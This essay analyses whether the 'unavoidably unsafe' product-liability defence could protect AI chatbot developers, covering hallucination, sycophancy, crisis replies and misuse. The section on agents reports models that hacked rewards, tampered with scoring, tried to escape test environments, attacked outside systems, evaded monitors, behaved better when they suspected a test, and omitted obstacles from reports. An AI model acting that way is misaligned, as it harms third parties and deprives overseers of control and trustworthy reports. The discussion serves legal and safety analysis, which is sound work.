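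A pesticide maker would therefore have to show that its product's usefulness greatly outweighed its risks and that no other product could do the job more safely. The product did not have to save lives, and preserving an apple crop might be enough. The parties disagreed about whether growers used Phosdrin to protect the harvest or mainly to make the apples look better, and Bridge left that question to a jury. According to Public Justice's *Guzman v. Amvac Chemical Corporation*, the suit ended on the eve of trial in May 2002, so no jury decided it.

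Amvac argued that it could not have sold Phosphamidon because a competitor held the rights. Bridge replied that if a company can compete only by selling an unreasonably unsafe design, it should leave the market to the safer product. By that reasoning, a developer could lose the defence because a rival's model handles suicidal users better, even if the developer has no access to the rival's methods. The developer could still argue that the rival's model does not do the same job at a similar cost.

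Justice Talmadge, joined by one colleague, would not have applied comment k. The legislature had left a section on unavoidably dangerous products out of the state's product liability statute, and he thought a manufacturer could make the same argument when the jury weighed risks and benefits. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) likewise treats a language model's design as not defective if no better design was available when the developer made the model. On that view, the ordinary test for a defect already provides the protection that comment k offers.

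### A truck computer and the New Jersey statute

Rulings on software are lacking because, as *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) reports, defective software had never led to a product liability verdict, and judges had rarely said whether software was a product. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) describe courts as now shifting from treating software as a service to treating it as a product, so the question of whether the rule covers software may come up soon.

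The closest decision concerns the X-300, an on-board truck computer. In August 1987 a driver for Rich Foods entered a construction zone at 60 miles an hour or more while typing data into it. The truck hit Anita Roberts's car and left her paraplegic. She argued that the manufacturer, Cadec, should have made the computer unusable while the truck was moving. Cadec admitted this was feasible but said drivers needed to record the mileage as they crossed a state line.

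The dispute turned on a New Jersey statute. New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Exemptions from liability* (2020) sets out three separate defences to a design claim:

1. No practical and technically feasible alternative would have prevented the harm without substantially impairing the product's function.
2. The harm came from an inherent characteristic of the product that ordinary users know about and would recognise.
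3. The harm came from "an unavoidably unsafe aspect of the product", and the product carried an adequate warning.

Cadec relied on the defence for inherent characteristics. In *Roberts v. Rich Foods, Inc* (1995), Justice Garibaldi of the Supreme Court of New Jersey held that a characteristic is inherent only if it is essential to the product's intended use, not merely desirable. A carving knife needs an exposed blade, but a lawn mower can cut grass with its blade covered. She sent the case back for a jury to decide whether the X-300 had to work in a moving truck, and noted that the answer might differ between pressing one button at the state line and making the ten-second entry that followed.

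The ability to discuss almost any subject is probably essential to a general-purpose chatbot, but insisting to a teenager that it is a real person is not. The developer would also have to show that ordinary users know about the danger. Users plausibly know that chatbots invent facts, but they are much less likely to know that chatbots can reinforce delusions. A 2025 New Jersey decision gives developers some support. According to Connell Foley's *NJ Appellate Division Issues Precedential Opinion on Manufacturers Duties*, the court held that a 2016 Honda was not defective for lacking optional lane-keeping technology, because drifting out of a lane is an inherent risk of driving that drivers understand. The comparison is limited, however, because a chatbot writes the reply itself, while a car is steered by its driver.

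New Jersey's version of comment k is a statutory defence for unavoidably unsafe aspects, and its words cover any product. The state's model jury instruction, New Jersey Courts' *Design Defect* (1999), leaves a blank for the product's name and requires the defendant to prove that the danger was unavoidable and that the warning was adequate. It mentions prescription drugs only when explaining how to judge warnings. The defence is still in New Jersey Statutes (2026). The state's supreme court has said that the defence adopts comment k, so a judge could read the comment's limits into it. But an AI developer would have a better textual argument in New Jersey than in a state that relies on the comment alone.

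The argument may not help developers much, though, because one that can prove a danger was unavoidable will usually qualify for the defence about feasible alternatives, which does not require a warning. The clause on unavoidably unsafe aspects would help only on the fixed-design reading.

Texas and California also have statutes on inherently unsafe products, but they cover common goods for personal consumption, such as sugar, butter and alcohol, and a chatbot is not that kind of product.

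### Testing the reasons for the medical exception

Judges have protected medicines for several reasons, and none fits general-purpose AI well. The clearest mismatch is regulatory approval. In Utah, Durham protected approved drugs because the FDA had already weighed their risks and benefits, but no American agency has to approve a general-purpose model before release. An article in Lawfare compares AI with drugs and medical devices, which are subject to both review before sale and lawsuits after harm, whereas AI so far is subject only to lawsuits. Amvac's pesticide Phosdrin had a federal registration, an approved label and special state rules, and the Washington court still would not exempt pesticides as a class. A developer that relies on its own tests, or on tests by outside evaluators it invited, has less regulatory review to point to than Amvac had.

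The second reason is that a doctor stands between the drug maker and the patient. Nobody plays that role between a chatbot's developer and its user. But the reason is weaker than it sounds, because Washington's courts first relied on it in a case about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that doctors inserted and that injured thousands of women. Vaccines given at mass clinics can also qualify without a prescriber if the maker warns people directly, so a product doesn't always need one. However, a parent at a clinic reads about a known risk just before the injection, while a chatbot user may encounter the danger months after clicking past the terms of use.

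A drug also has a defined use, which allows a court to weigh its benefits to patients against its harms. The Washington court could consider what Phosdrin did for apples. The purpose of a general-purpose model is so broad that almost any risk looks small beside it. *Roberts* discusses a federal judge who faced a similar problem with motorcycles. The plaintiff, who had injured his legs, described a motorcycle as a means of transport, which makes a car look like a safer design. The judge described it as a light, open vehicle, which makes leg injuries a risk the rider accepts. An appeals court later sent the case back because the evidence on crash bars was in dispute. A developer would likewise describe its product as an assistant for everything, while a bereaved family would describe it as a companion for a lonely boy.

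Any industry can argue that liability will drive a needed product off the market. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* points out that innovative technologies have often had limited exposure to lawsuits, including COVID vaccines, rocket launches and internet communications. These examples show that protection and innovation often go together, but not that protection caused the innovation. Congress also granted most of those protections by statute, after deciding which industries needed them. There is little sign so far that ChatGPT will disappear, since it has stayed on the market as lawsuits against OpenAI multiplied. A more realistic worry is that developers will withdraw particular uses, for example by making their chatbots refuse to discuss mental illness or medication with anyone.

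### The arguments for and against extending the defence

The text of comment k favours developers, since it refers to "some products", not only medicines, and the Washington court read it that way. General-purpose models also have wide benefits. The same system can explain a diagnosis, help design an experiment and write software, and some people who ask it about their symptoms have no doctor to consult.

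Knowledge of AI risks is also limited. Ramakrishnan calls the risks of the most advanced models novel and poorly understood, notes that society relies on developers to discover them, and expects the threat of liability to discourage developers from looking. A defence that required thorough testing and open disclosure could reward those that look. This seems the best argument for extending the rule, because the public would get something in return. It works only if courts still hold developers liable for unknown risks that a diligent developer would have found, as under *Borel* and the Colorado decision.

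Developers also compare themselves to the maker of an electric motor, who cannot control whether a customer builds a blender or a bomb. The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies* rejects the comparison, arguing that consumer chatbots are carefully designed products that reflect thousands of decisions. The comparison fits a company that licenses a bare model to other businesses better than one that runs its own app and chooses the chatbot's personality.

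The same ignorance is also an argument against extending the rule. *Unsettled Law* (2024) observes that developers are probably the only people in a position to prevent harm from foreseeable uses, and asks whether they should be allowed to release a model if they cannot do so. Comment k allows the sale of the rabies vaccine because the alternative was certain death. For a chatbot, the alternative is usually an older model, a search engine or a conversation with a person. Page would go further and impose strict liability for dangers unknown at the time of sale, as a modest incentive to improve safety and because consumers reasonably expect it.

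Any protection for AI developers would also have to be short-lived, because they can change their products faster than vaccine makers can. A new vaccine needs new trials, so the makers of the whole-cell pertussis vaccine could not have replaced it within a month. An AI developer can change a model's instructions or filters in a day and retrain the model in weeks or months. Some changes fail or cause new problems, but a danger that nobody could avoid in January may be avoidable by June.

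On balance, the case for protecting all general-purpose models as a class is weak. California gave prescription drugs that protection, but a regulator and a doctor make some of the judgments about drugs that a jury would otherwise make. The case for letting a developer try to prove that a particular danger was unavoidable is much stronger, and Washington's approach to pesticides offers a template.

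### Protecting some uses and not others

A court that let developers invoke the rule would soon have to decide whether to judge the model as a whole or each use separately. Suppose a model gives its users $900 million a year in benefits from research and programming, while its companion role-play gives them $20 million in enjoyment and causes $60 million in injuries. The model's total benefits are more than fifteen times its harms, but the role-play does three times as much harm as good.

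The figures for the whole model apply only if the developer cannot restrict the role-play without losing the model's other benefits. If a filter can block the role-play without affecting the researchers, their $900 million in benefits does not excuse the injuries. If the filter would also spoil $50 million worth of research help, blocking the role-play would lose $70 million in benefits to prevent $60 million in harm, and the danger would be worth accepting. So a court should count only the benefits that the safer design would sacrifice. *Roberts* already followed this approach, since the jury could consider disabling the ten-second entry while keeping the button.

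Other sources give a court some support for dividing a product. Comment k refers to a product's "intended and ordinary use", and the New Jersey clause protects an unsafe "aspect" of a product. Dubofsky noted that a product might be unavoidably unsafe in its most common use and yet carry an implied warranty of fitness for another use, and that comment k would not defeat a claim on that warranty. The remark concerned warranties, so it supports dividing a product in design claims only by analogy. The 1998 Restatement's rule for drugs weighs against division, because it protects a drug that helps one class of patients from design claims brought by all other patients. But that rule depends on doctors keeping the drug away from the wrong patients.

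Courts could most easily distinguish between separate products built on one model. A hospital might use the model to summarise patient records for its doctors, while the developer runs a chatbot for the public. The hospital tool has a defined use, its benefit is measurable, and a doctor reads the summary before anyone acts on it. If the FDA approved the tool as a medical device, the developer might not need a court to extend the rule, since courts have long applied comment k to devices. The public chatbot has none of these features, so a court could refuse the defence there without contradicting itself.

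Dividing up a single chatbot is harder, because conversations drift. In Mathias Habib's case, it is not obvious whether the boy was using a philosophy tutor or a companion. Two judges could easily classify the same chat differently, and that kind of unpredictability led California to abandon case-by-case rulings for drugs. A court can avoid some of the unpredictability by asking about the danger instead of the topic. In Habib's case, it would ask whether ChatGPT could have recognised that the boy was at risk and responded safely, whatever he was using it for. The developer holds most of the evidence on that question.

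## Which dangers of general-purpose models can be avoided

An AI developer would find it harder to prove that a danger was unavoidable for some kinds of harm than for others. Developers have cut some harmful behaviour by more than half in a couple of months. Other dangers come from the same knowledge that makes the models useful and are much harder to remove.

### False statements

Chatbots often invent facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open-source model for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. A wrong birthday is harmless, but the same fault can produce an invented drug dose or court decision.

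Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, trace hallucination to both stages of training. In the first stage, a model can learn spelling from enough text because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so the model has to have seen each one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that a model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. The prediction uses the share of facts that appear only once because that share is a good estimate of how much the text leaves out, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing.

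The underlying theorem relates a model's errors in writing to its errors in judging. Suppose someone uses the model to sort statements, half of them valid and half errors chosen at random. Apart from some corrections that are usually small, the share of errors in what the model writes will be at least twice the share of statements it sorts wrongly. For facts with no pattern, sorting is close to guesswork, so the model will write many errors even if its training text contained none.

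Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage that. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. The researchers suggest deducting points for wrong answers and telling the model about the penalty. If *t* is the required confidence, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and "I don't know" scores 0. With *t* at 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would then lose an average of 3 points by answering (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 9), so it does better to abstain. Under the usual scoring, the same guess would earn an average of 0.6 points.

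*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so training on their ratings rewards confident invention. The same paper argues that basic limits guarantee some errors whatever the incentives. The danger is therefore partly inherent and partly the result of choices about scoring.

Small experiments suggest that having models abstain reduces wrong answers without much loss of performance. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), a system that combined an instruction to abstain with another safeguard answered when it should not have in 0–4% of cases,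 but two of the three models also declined about 10% of the questions they could have answered. That test had only 50 questions and the models are now old, so these figures are rough at best.

Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions, can answer 800 correctly, and would guess wrongly on the other 200. If it abstains on all 200 but also withholds 10% of its correct answers, users avoid 200 wrong answers and lose 80 right ones. They are better off if a wrong answer harms them more than 40% as much as a right answer helps them. That is obviously true for questions about drug doses, but perhaps not for pub quizzes. A developer could therefore require the model to be more confident before answering medical questions than trivia, and a plaintiff injured by an invented dose would ask why the developer had not done so.

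The developer might answer that a cautious model ranks lower on public leaderboards and loses customers. Kalai and colleagues do think the whole field has to change its tests. But the developer's argument is about competition, and the Washington court rejected a similar one when Amvac said a rival owned the rights to the safer pesticide.

Some errors disappear when the model improves. One model, asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, answered 2 or 3 in all ten tries, while a related model that reasons step by step spelled out the word and got it right. Newer models can also get worse in some ways. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that the new models did about as well as their predecessor on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's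 coding tool substantially reduced these omissions, so this problem was also at least partly avoidable.

Court cases invented by AI have already got many lawyers into trouble. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) argues from a deliberately simplified model that such inventions are a foreseeable result of the technology's design. Foreseeability alone would not rule out protection under comment k, because doctors also foresaw the harm from the rabies vaccine, but it would make a failure to warn much harder to excuse.

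### Replies to users in crisis or delusion

People tend to like being agreed with, so training a chatbot on their preferences can teach it to flatter them. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company scores replies during reinforcement learning on several signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, this signal weakened the main one that had kept flattery in check.

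OpenAI did not require a model to pass a test for flattery before release. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and the company released it. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's written instructions. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

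It would be very hard to call this danger unavoidable. OpenAI already had a safer version, it knew that flattery was a risk, and some of its own testers had doubts. Fortune (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who pointed out that the company's published specification has a section against sycophancy. But the update was live for only a few days, while the lawsuits over GPT-4o describe months of conversation. The episode shows that OpenAI could have avoided the extra flattery in that update, but it is much weaker evidence of how much flattery remained in the version OpenAI restored.

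OpenAI has a better argument about the remaining dangers. Its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* observes that one default personality cannot suit 500 million weekly users. A reply that comforts a nervous student could encourage a man with delusions. A developer that made its chatbot colder for everyone would deprive users like the student of that comfort.

By October 2025 OpenAI had a more targeted fix. More than 170 clinicians helped it write detailed guides to good and bad replies, which it used to train and test a new version of GPT-5. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares that version with the one from August. Each test used more than 1,000 conversations that OpenAI chose because they were difficult, so the failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

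| Type of conversation | August model: replies that met the standard | October model: replies that met the standard | Estimated fall in failing replies in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 27% | 92% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% | about 80% |

These are large improvements for a couple of months' work, and they weaken any developer's claim that nobody knew how to do better. The methods (writing guides, training models on them and testing the results) do not look like a scientific breakthrough. A family suing over an earlier model would still have to persuade the court that the methods would have worked on that model at that time.

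The size of the improvement is less certain than the table suggests, because OpenAI wrote the standard and automated graders produced the test scores. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found a smaller gain, 39–52% fewer undesirable replies, though against a different baseline. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time, so some of the remaining failures are disagreements about what a good reply is, and a court should not expect a developer to reach 100%.

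The remaining danger is large because so many people use ChatGPT. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 700 million weekly users, that is about a million people every week. If ChatGPT mishandled the conversations of 1% of them, it would fail about 10,000 people a week.

The drawbacks of the fix depend mostly on what the system does when it detects a crisis. Crises are rare, so any detector raises many false alarms. Suppose 700 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, which is about OpenAI's estimate, and a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 630 people correctly and nearly 10,000 by mistake, or about 16 false alarms for each real case. That would be intolerable if the system responded by calling the police, but most people will hardly notice a gentler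 and more careful reply. OpenAI later added safety summaries, which help ChatGPT recognise a risk that becomes clear only over time. In OpenAI's internal tests, users showed no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without the summaries.

Since 2025 this kind of testing has become routine. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers mental-health tests in which simulated users try to draw out bad replies, and has a separate section on users under 18. A developer that skipped such tests in 2026 would struggle to show that it had done what was feasible.

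### Help for people who intend harm

A model trained on chemistry texts can help a nurse treat a poisoning, but it can also help a poisoner. Training teaches both abilities at once because they rely on mostly the same knowledge, and later training to be helpful applies to anyone who asks. The developer usually cannot tell the nurse from the poisoner, because people who intend harm rarely say so.

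Developers can remove dangerous material from the training text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested this on small models by filtering out material related to biological weapons. The filtered models lacked that knowledge and performed as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects, but they could still use dangerous information that turned up in the conversation, for example from a web search. Filtering the training text is especially valuable for a model that anyone can download, because a user who runs a copy can delete any filter added after training. It is less useful for dangers that arise from ordinary knowledge, since a developer can't remove everything a stalker might find helpful.

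For models that run on the developer's own computers, the main safeguard is a classifier, a second program that reads requests and replies and blocks the dangerous ones. *Constitutional Classifiers*, published by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic in early 2025, reports that in automated tests one classifier cut the success rate of disguised requests for dangerous help from 86% to about 4%. It also made the chatbot refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added about 24% to the computing needed to run the model. Those drawbacks are worth accepting to prevent a mass poisoning, but a developer would hardly accept them to block every insulting poem.

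Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company's generally released models, such as Claude Fable 5, come with classifiers that block activities such as writing malware, while selected testers and early partners use models without them. This lets the company serve security researchers without giving everyone the same abilities, and a plaintiff could cite it to show that restricting access is feasible.

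Even so, much of this danger is hard to avoid. A person can ask a series of questions that each look innocent, and a refusal doesn't prevent an injury if the same facts are in a textbook. The number of injuries a classifier prevents is also very hard to measure, because someone whose request is blocked may give up, try another chatbot, or never have been serious. Comment k fits this danger better than it fits the others, at least where the chatbot gave information that served many honest users and nothing in the conversation hinted at violence. It fits poorly if the user described a plan to kill people and the chatbot helped with the next step.

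### Agents that exceed their authority

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Developers train agents largely on practice tasks that software grades. If the agent can fool the grader, or can't finish the task honestly, training rewards it for cheating. Engineers call this reward hacking.

In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its practice tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems, including flaws that let a model cheat. It had been producing the tasks faster than it could check them, and its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. To find out how much this mattered, it trained a model on 80 real tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked outside systems, tampered with its own scoring and gave advice on making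 biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before that training nor the company's public models behaved as badly.

This is good evidence that carefully checking training tasks avoids some of the danger. It doesn't show that checking would avoid all of it, and Anthropic says cheating in training is not the only cause.

The most serious known case happened in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The institute ran the model with internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to slip malicious code into a software project whose maintainer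 had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises to see how often each would attack an outsider. They also looked at the reasoning the models wrote when they stopped short of an attack.

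| Model | Runs in which it attempted the attack | Main reason in its written reasoning for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
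| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The better behavior of the later Claude models does not reliably show that the problem is going away, as a developer might argue, or that it was avoidable all along, as a plaintiff might. These models wrote much more often than earlier ones that they might be in a test of their alignment, so they may have behaved better because of the test. GPT-5.5 has a perfect score mainly because it ran into practical obstacles.

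A model's results can depend heavily on the test, as GPT-6 Astra's did. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases on OpenAI's own test, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards. On the institute's test, it attempted the attack in 32% of runs. But in 89% of them it wrote in its reasoning, correctly, that the tool results were fabricated, so nobody knows what it would do on the real internet. Under *Toner*, a developer has to prove unavoidability, and a court might well find this kind of evidence inconclusive.

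Instructions help but do not reliably prevent attacks. In a replay of the July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues inserted a notice not to attack into the model's summary of its own work, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Most of the tested models often attacked in situations where they said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people.

Containment is a better safeguard, because it works even when the model behaves badly. After the incidents, Anthropic gave its own tests several layers of protection instead of one. It isolated high-risk tests more strictly, told models explicitly what was off limits, and added a monitor that blocks suspicious actions, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI monitors all tool use by customers of GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour, "with significant compute cost".

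Containment makes agents less useful and requires more computing. An agent without internet access cannot book a flight, and one that asks permission for every click is of little use. Monitoring also misses things. GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when the company asked it to try. Still, the worst incidents seem to be rare. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The review found the four incidents the company already knew about, all from security tests built by the same partner, and nothing else as severe.

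For a court, the injury may be avoidable even if the agent's behaviour is not. A developer might prove that nobody can yet train an agent that never oversteps its authority. But if the agent empties a customer's bank account, the customer can answer that the agent never needed the power to move more than $100 without approval. Comment k would help the developer only if the injury came from an ability that the task required and that no reasonable limit or monitor would have controlled.

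### What an impossibility proof can show

Developers will probably cite mathematical proofs that language models must make errors. The proofs are correct, but they don't show that the errors of a chatbot on sale are unavoidable, which is what a court has to decide. The theorem of Kalai and colleagues gives a minimum error rate over a large set of questions. It applies to a model that has completed only the first stage of training and whose probabilities match those in its training text. They write that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models", meaning models at that stage. Companies train their chatbots much further before selling them, and a chatbot can avoid an error by saying "I don't know" to a hard question.

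Kalai and colleagues cite a stronger result that helps developers. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. A developer can therefore argue that perfect accuracy would reduce breadth, which is what people pay for. A court should accept that as a reason not to expect perfection. But the result doesn't show how much breadth a particular improvement would sacrifice. Removing the first thousand errors may sacrifice very little, even if removing the last would sacrifice a great deal.

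Suppose a proof established that any useful general model must give at least 2 dangerous medical answers in every 100,000, and a company's chatbot gives 20. Only 2 of the 20 are unavoidable, so there is a 90% chance that a patient harmed by one of them was harmed by an avoidable error, which is far more than a civil plaintiff has to show. If the company had brought the rate down to 3, the chance would be only one in three, and the proof would be a good defence against most claims. An impossibility proof therefore gives a developer little protection unless its error rate is already close to the limit.

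The percentages are only averages, and a court would prefer evidence about the conversation that preceded the injury. An expert could get it by adapting the method of Järviniemi and colleagues to a chat log. They took a summary of the agent's work just before the attack, changed one part of it, let the model continue many times, and counted how often it attacked. Suppose the original chatbot gives a harmful reply in 20 of 25 replays of the fatal conversation, and a version with the missing safeguard added does so in only 2. That is strong evidence that the safeguard would have prevented the reply. If both versions give a harmful reply in 20 replays, the developer has good evidence that the safeguard would have made no difference.

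To replay the conversation, the expert needs the old model and the full log, both of which the developer has. The replay can't show how the conversation would have continued after a better reply, because nobody knows what the user would have typed next. Even without the original reply, the death might still have happened.

### A safer design or a different product

Courts have had to decide whether a plaintiff's alternative is a safer version of the same product or a different product, in the way that Therabot is a different product from ChatGPT. In 1974 a federal appeals court compared a Volkswagen microbus with other vehicles of its type rather than with ordinary cars, although a car's longer front end would have protected the passenger better. In a 2016 case before Alabama's highest court, a family argued that a smoke alarm with two kinds of sensor would have been safer than their alarm,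 which had one. The court similarly treated the two-sensor alarm as a different and more expensive product.

If there is no safer version, the plaintiff has to argue that nobody should sell the product, and judges rarely accept that. New Jersey's highest court let a jury consider the argument in a 1983 case about an above-ground swimming pool, and Maryland's highest court held the makers of cheap handguns strictly liable in 1985. The two states' legislatures later cut back these rulings. Under the comments to the 1998 Restatement, common products such as alcohol, guns and above-ground pools are defective only if the plaintiff meets the usual requirements, such as proving a reasonable alternative design. The comments leave room for an exception for products that are extremely dangerous and nearly useless, such as a toy gun that fires hard pellets at high speed.

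A general-purpose chatbot has many uses, so a family that argues OpenAI should not have sold one at all will probably lose. The family needs to propose a design change, and OpenAI will then argue that the change would make the chatbot a different product.

Developers can argue most strongly that a danger is unavoidable when avoiding it would require a narrower model. Kalai and colleagues point out that a developer could build a system that never invents facts by giving it a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and having it say "I don't know" to everything else. That system would not be a safer version of ChatGPT, because it could not do most of what ChatGPT does. It is more debatable whether a chatbot that refuses to discuss any medical question would be a safer version of the same product. As under *Kearl*, the answer depends on how the court describes the product's purpose.

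But software, unlike a smoke alarm, can behave differently in different conversations. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) describes a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which use more computation for each reply. Someone using ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet would never notice. A safeguard like this leaves the product the same for nearly everyone, so a court should treat it as an alternative design. The argument about different products works only against changes that most users would notice and dislike.

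Delaying a release doesn't really change a model's design, so a plaintiff would do better to argue that the company should have released the improved version first. Whether that would have helped depends on what people would have used in the meantime. When OpenAI released its flattering update in April 2025, the alternative was the earlier GPT-4o, which the company itself described as more balanced. If it had held back the August version of GPT-5 until October, some users would have spent those weeks with GPT-4o, which clinicians rated worse than the October model. Those ratings don't show whether GPT-4o was safer than the August model, so the case for delay there is much weaker. Releasing a model before testing it properly is a separate complaint that fits negligence better than design defect.

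A version closed to minors is easier to classify, because the product stays the same for adults apart from the age check. The developer may also already offer a similar version for children. OpenAI (2025) said that it was building a system to predict whether a user is under 18, and that it sends users it identifies as minors to a more protected version of ChatGPT. A company that offers two versions can hardly claim that the safer one is infeasible, although it can argue about the errors in sorting users by age. A strict age check will lock out some adults and a lax one will let in some minors, and a court would have to decide which mistake is worse. For a companion app that talks romantically to its users, a court should easily find that letting in minors is worse. Closing a homework helper to all teenagers would exclude many of the people it was made for, so a protected version for them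 is the more reasonable alternative.

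## What a protected developer would still owe

If a developer persuades a judge that nobody could have removed the danger that led to a user's death, the family loses its strict liability claim about the design, but the case continues. Even in California, where drug makers are never strictly liable for a prescription drug's design, patients can still sue over manufacturing defects, negligent design, and failure to warn of risks that the company knew or could reasonably have known about, according to the California Supreme Court in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (2026). If the company misled people, they can also sue under consumer-protection law and sometimes for fraud.

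Negligent design is this family's weakest claim. In California, a negligence claim about a product still requires proof of a defect, so a jury would have to disagree with the judge about much the same evidence. The family has better prospects with claims about what the company told its users and what it did after release.

### Risks the developer could have known about

Carl Anderson, an electrician at the Long Beach Naval Shipyard, sued asbestos manufacturers, alleging that he had developed asbestosis from working near people who installed and removed insulation. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), the California Supreme Court let the manufacturers present evidence that nobody could have known of the danger when they sold their products. It reasoned that liability for unknowable dangers would make a manufacturer the "virtual insurer" of its product's safe use. The court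 had already adopted this rule for drugs and now extended it to other products, so an AI developer could rely on it whether or not comment k covers software.

Upjohn, the maker of the sleeping pill Halcion, later asked for a more lenient rule for drugs, under which a patient would have to prove negligence. The California Supreme Court refused in *Carlin v. Superior Court* (1996). Negligence and strict liability differ when a company's own tests contradict what other scientists have found. A careful company might reasonably trust its own tests and decide not to warn, which could defeat a negligence claim. Under strict liability, it would still be liable if the scientific community knew of the danger, even if no other company in its industry gave a warning.

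This could easily happen with chatbots, since developers hold most of the data and run most of the tests. If a company found in its tests that its model rarely reinforced delusions, but psychiatrists were publishing convincing reports that it did, the company would still have to warn users.

The date of the chat matters too. A family suing over a chat in June 2024 would have to show that researchers could have recognised the danger by then. This would be much easier to show for a chat in late 2025, after OpenAI withdrew its flattering update and published estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis or suicidal planning.

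Developers do not have to warn about speculative or negligible risks, partly because too many warnings would weaken the important ones. If a drug company gives the FDA all its data and the agency forbids a warning because the evidence is inconclusive, a court will accept that there was no known risk. Developers lack this defence because no agency reviews a chatbot's warnings in that way.

### No doctor between the chatbot and the user

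Most manufacturers have to warn the people who use their products, but the makers of prescription drugs and many medical devices only have to warn the doctor. The California Supreme Court explained in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC* (2024) that patients usually cannot evaluate technical information about a treatment and might endanger their lives by reacting to it on their own. A doctor can weigh it against the patient's needs and pass on what matters. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026), a paper on AI and misdiagnosis, adds that when courts developed the rule, drug companies had no feasible way to warn patients directly.

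Neither reason applies to a public chatbot, because the developer can show a message to any user at any moment and no expert reads the replies first. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) describes a study that asked ChatGPT whether patients could safely take Paxlovid, a Covid treatment, with the heart drug verapamil. ChatGPT reported no interaction, although any prescriber would recognise the danger. Etkin and Joralemon suggest that doctors may have to ask patients whether they have taken prescribing advice from a chatbot. A doctor could then check the advice, but only for patients who see one in time.

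A hospital tool looks closer to a prescription drug, because a doctor reads its output. But the paper on misdiagnosis argues that a busy clinician is less able than the developer to notice when a fluent answer rests on invented evidence. A court might accept a warning to the hospital as enough for errors a doctor can easily check, such as a wrong dose, but not for a convincing summary of a study that does not exist.

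### What an adequate warning would look like

*Winters v. OpenAI*, a health care case, is now part of the San Francisco proceeding. The plaintiff wants comprehensive safety warnings and a pause of ChatGPT Health until independent auditors have examined it, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*. OpenAI responded that its terms of service tell users not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of medical guidance, as scenarica reports in *The Warning Label*.

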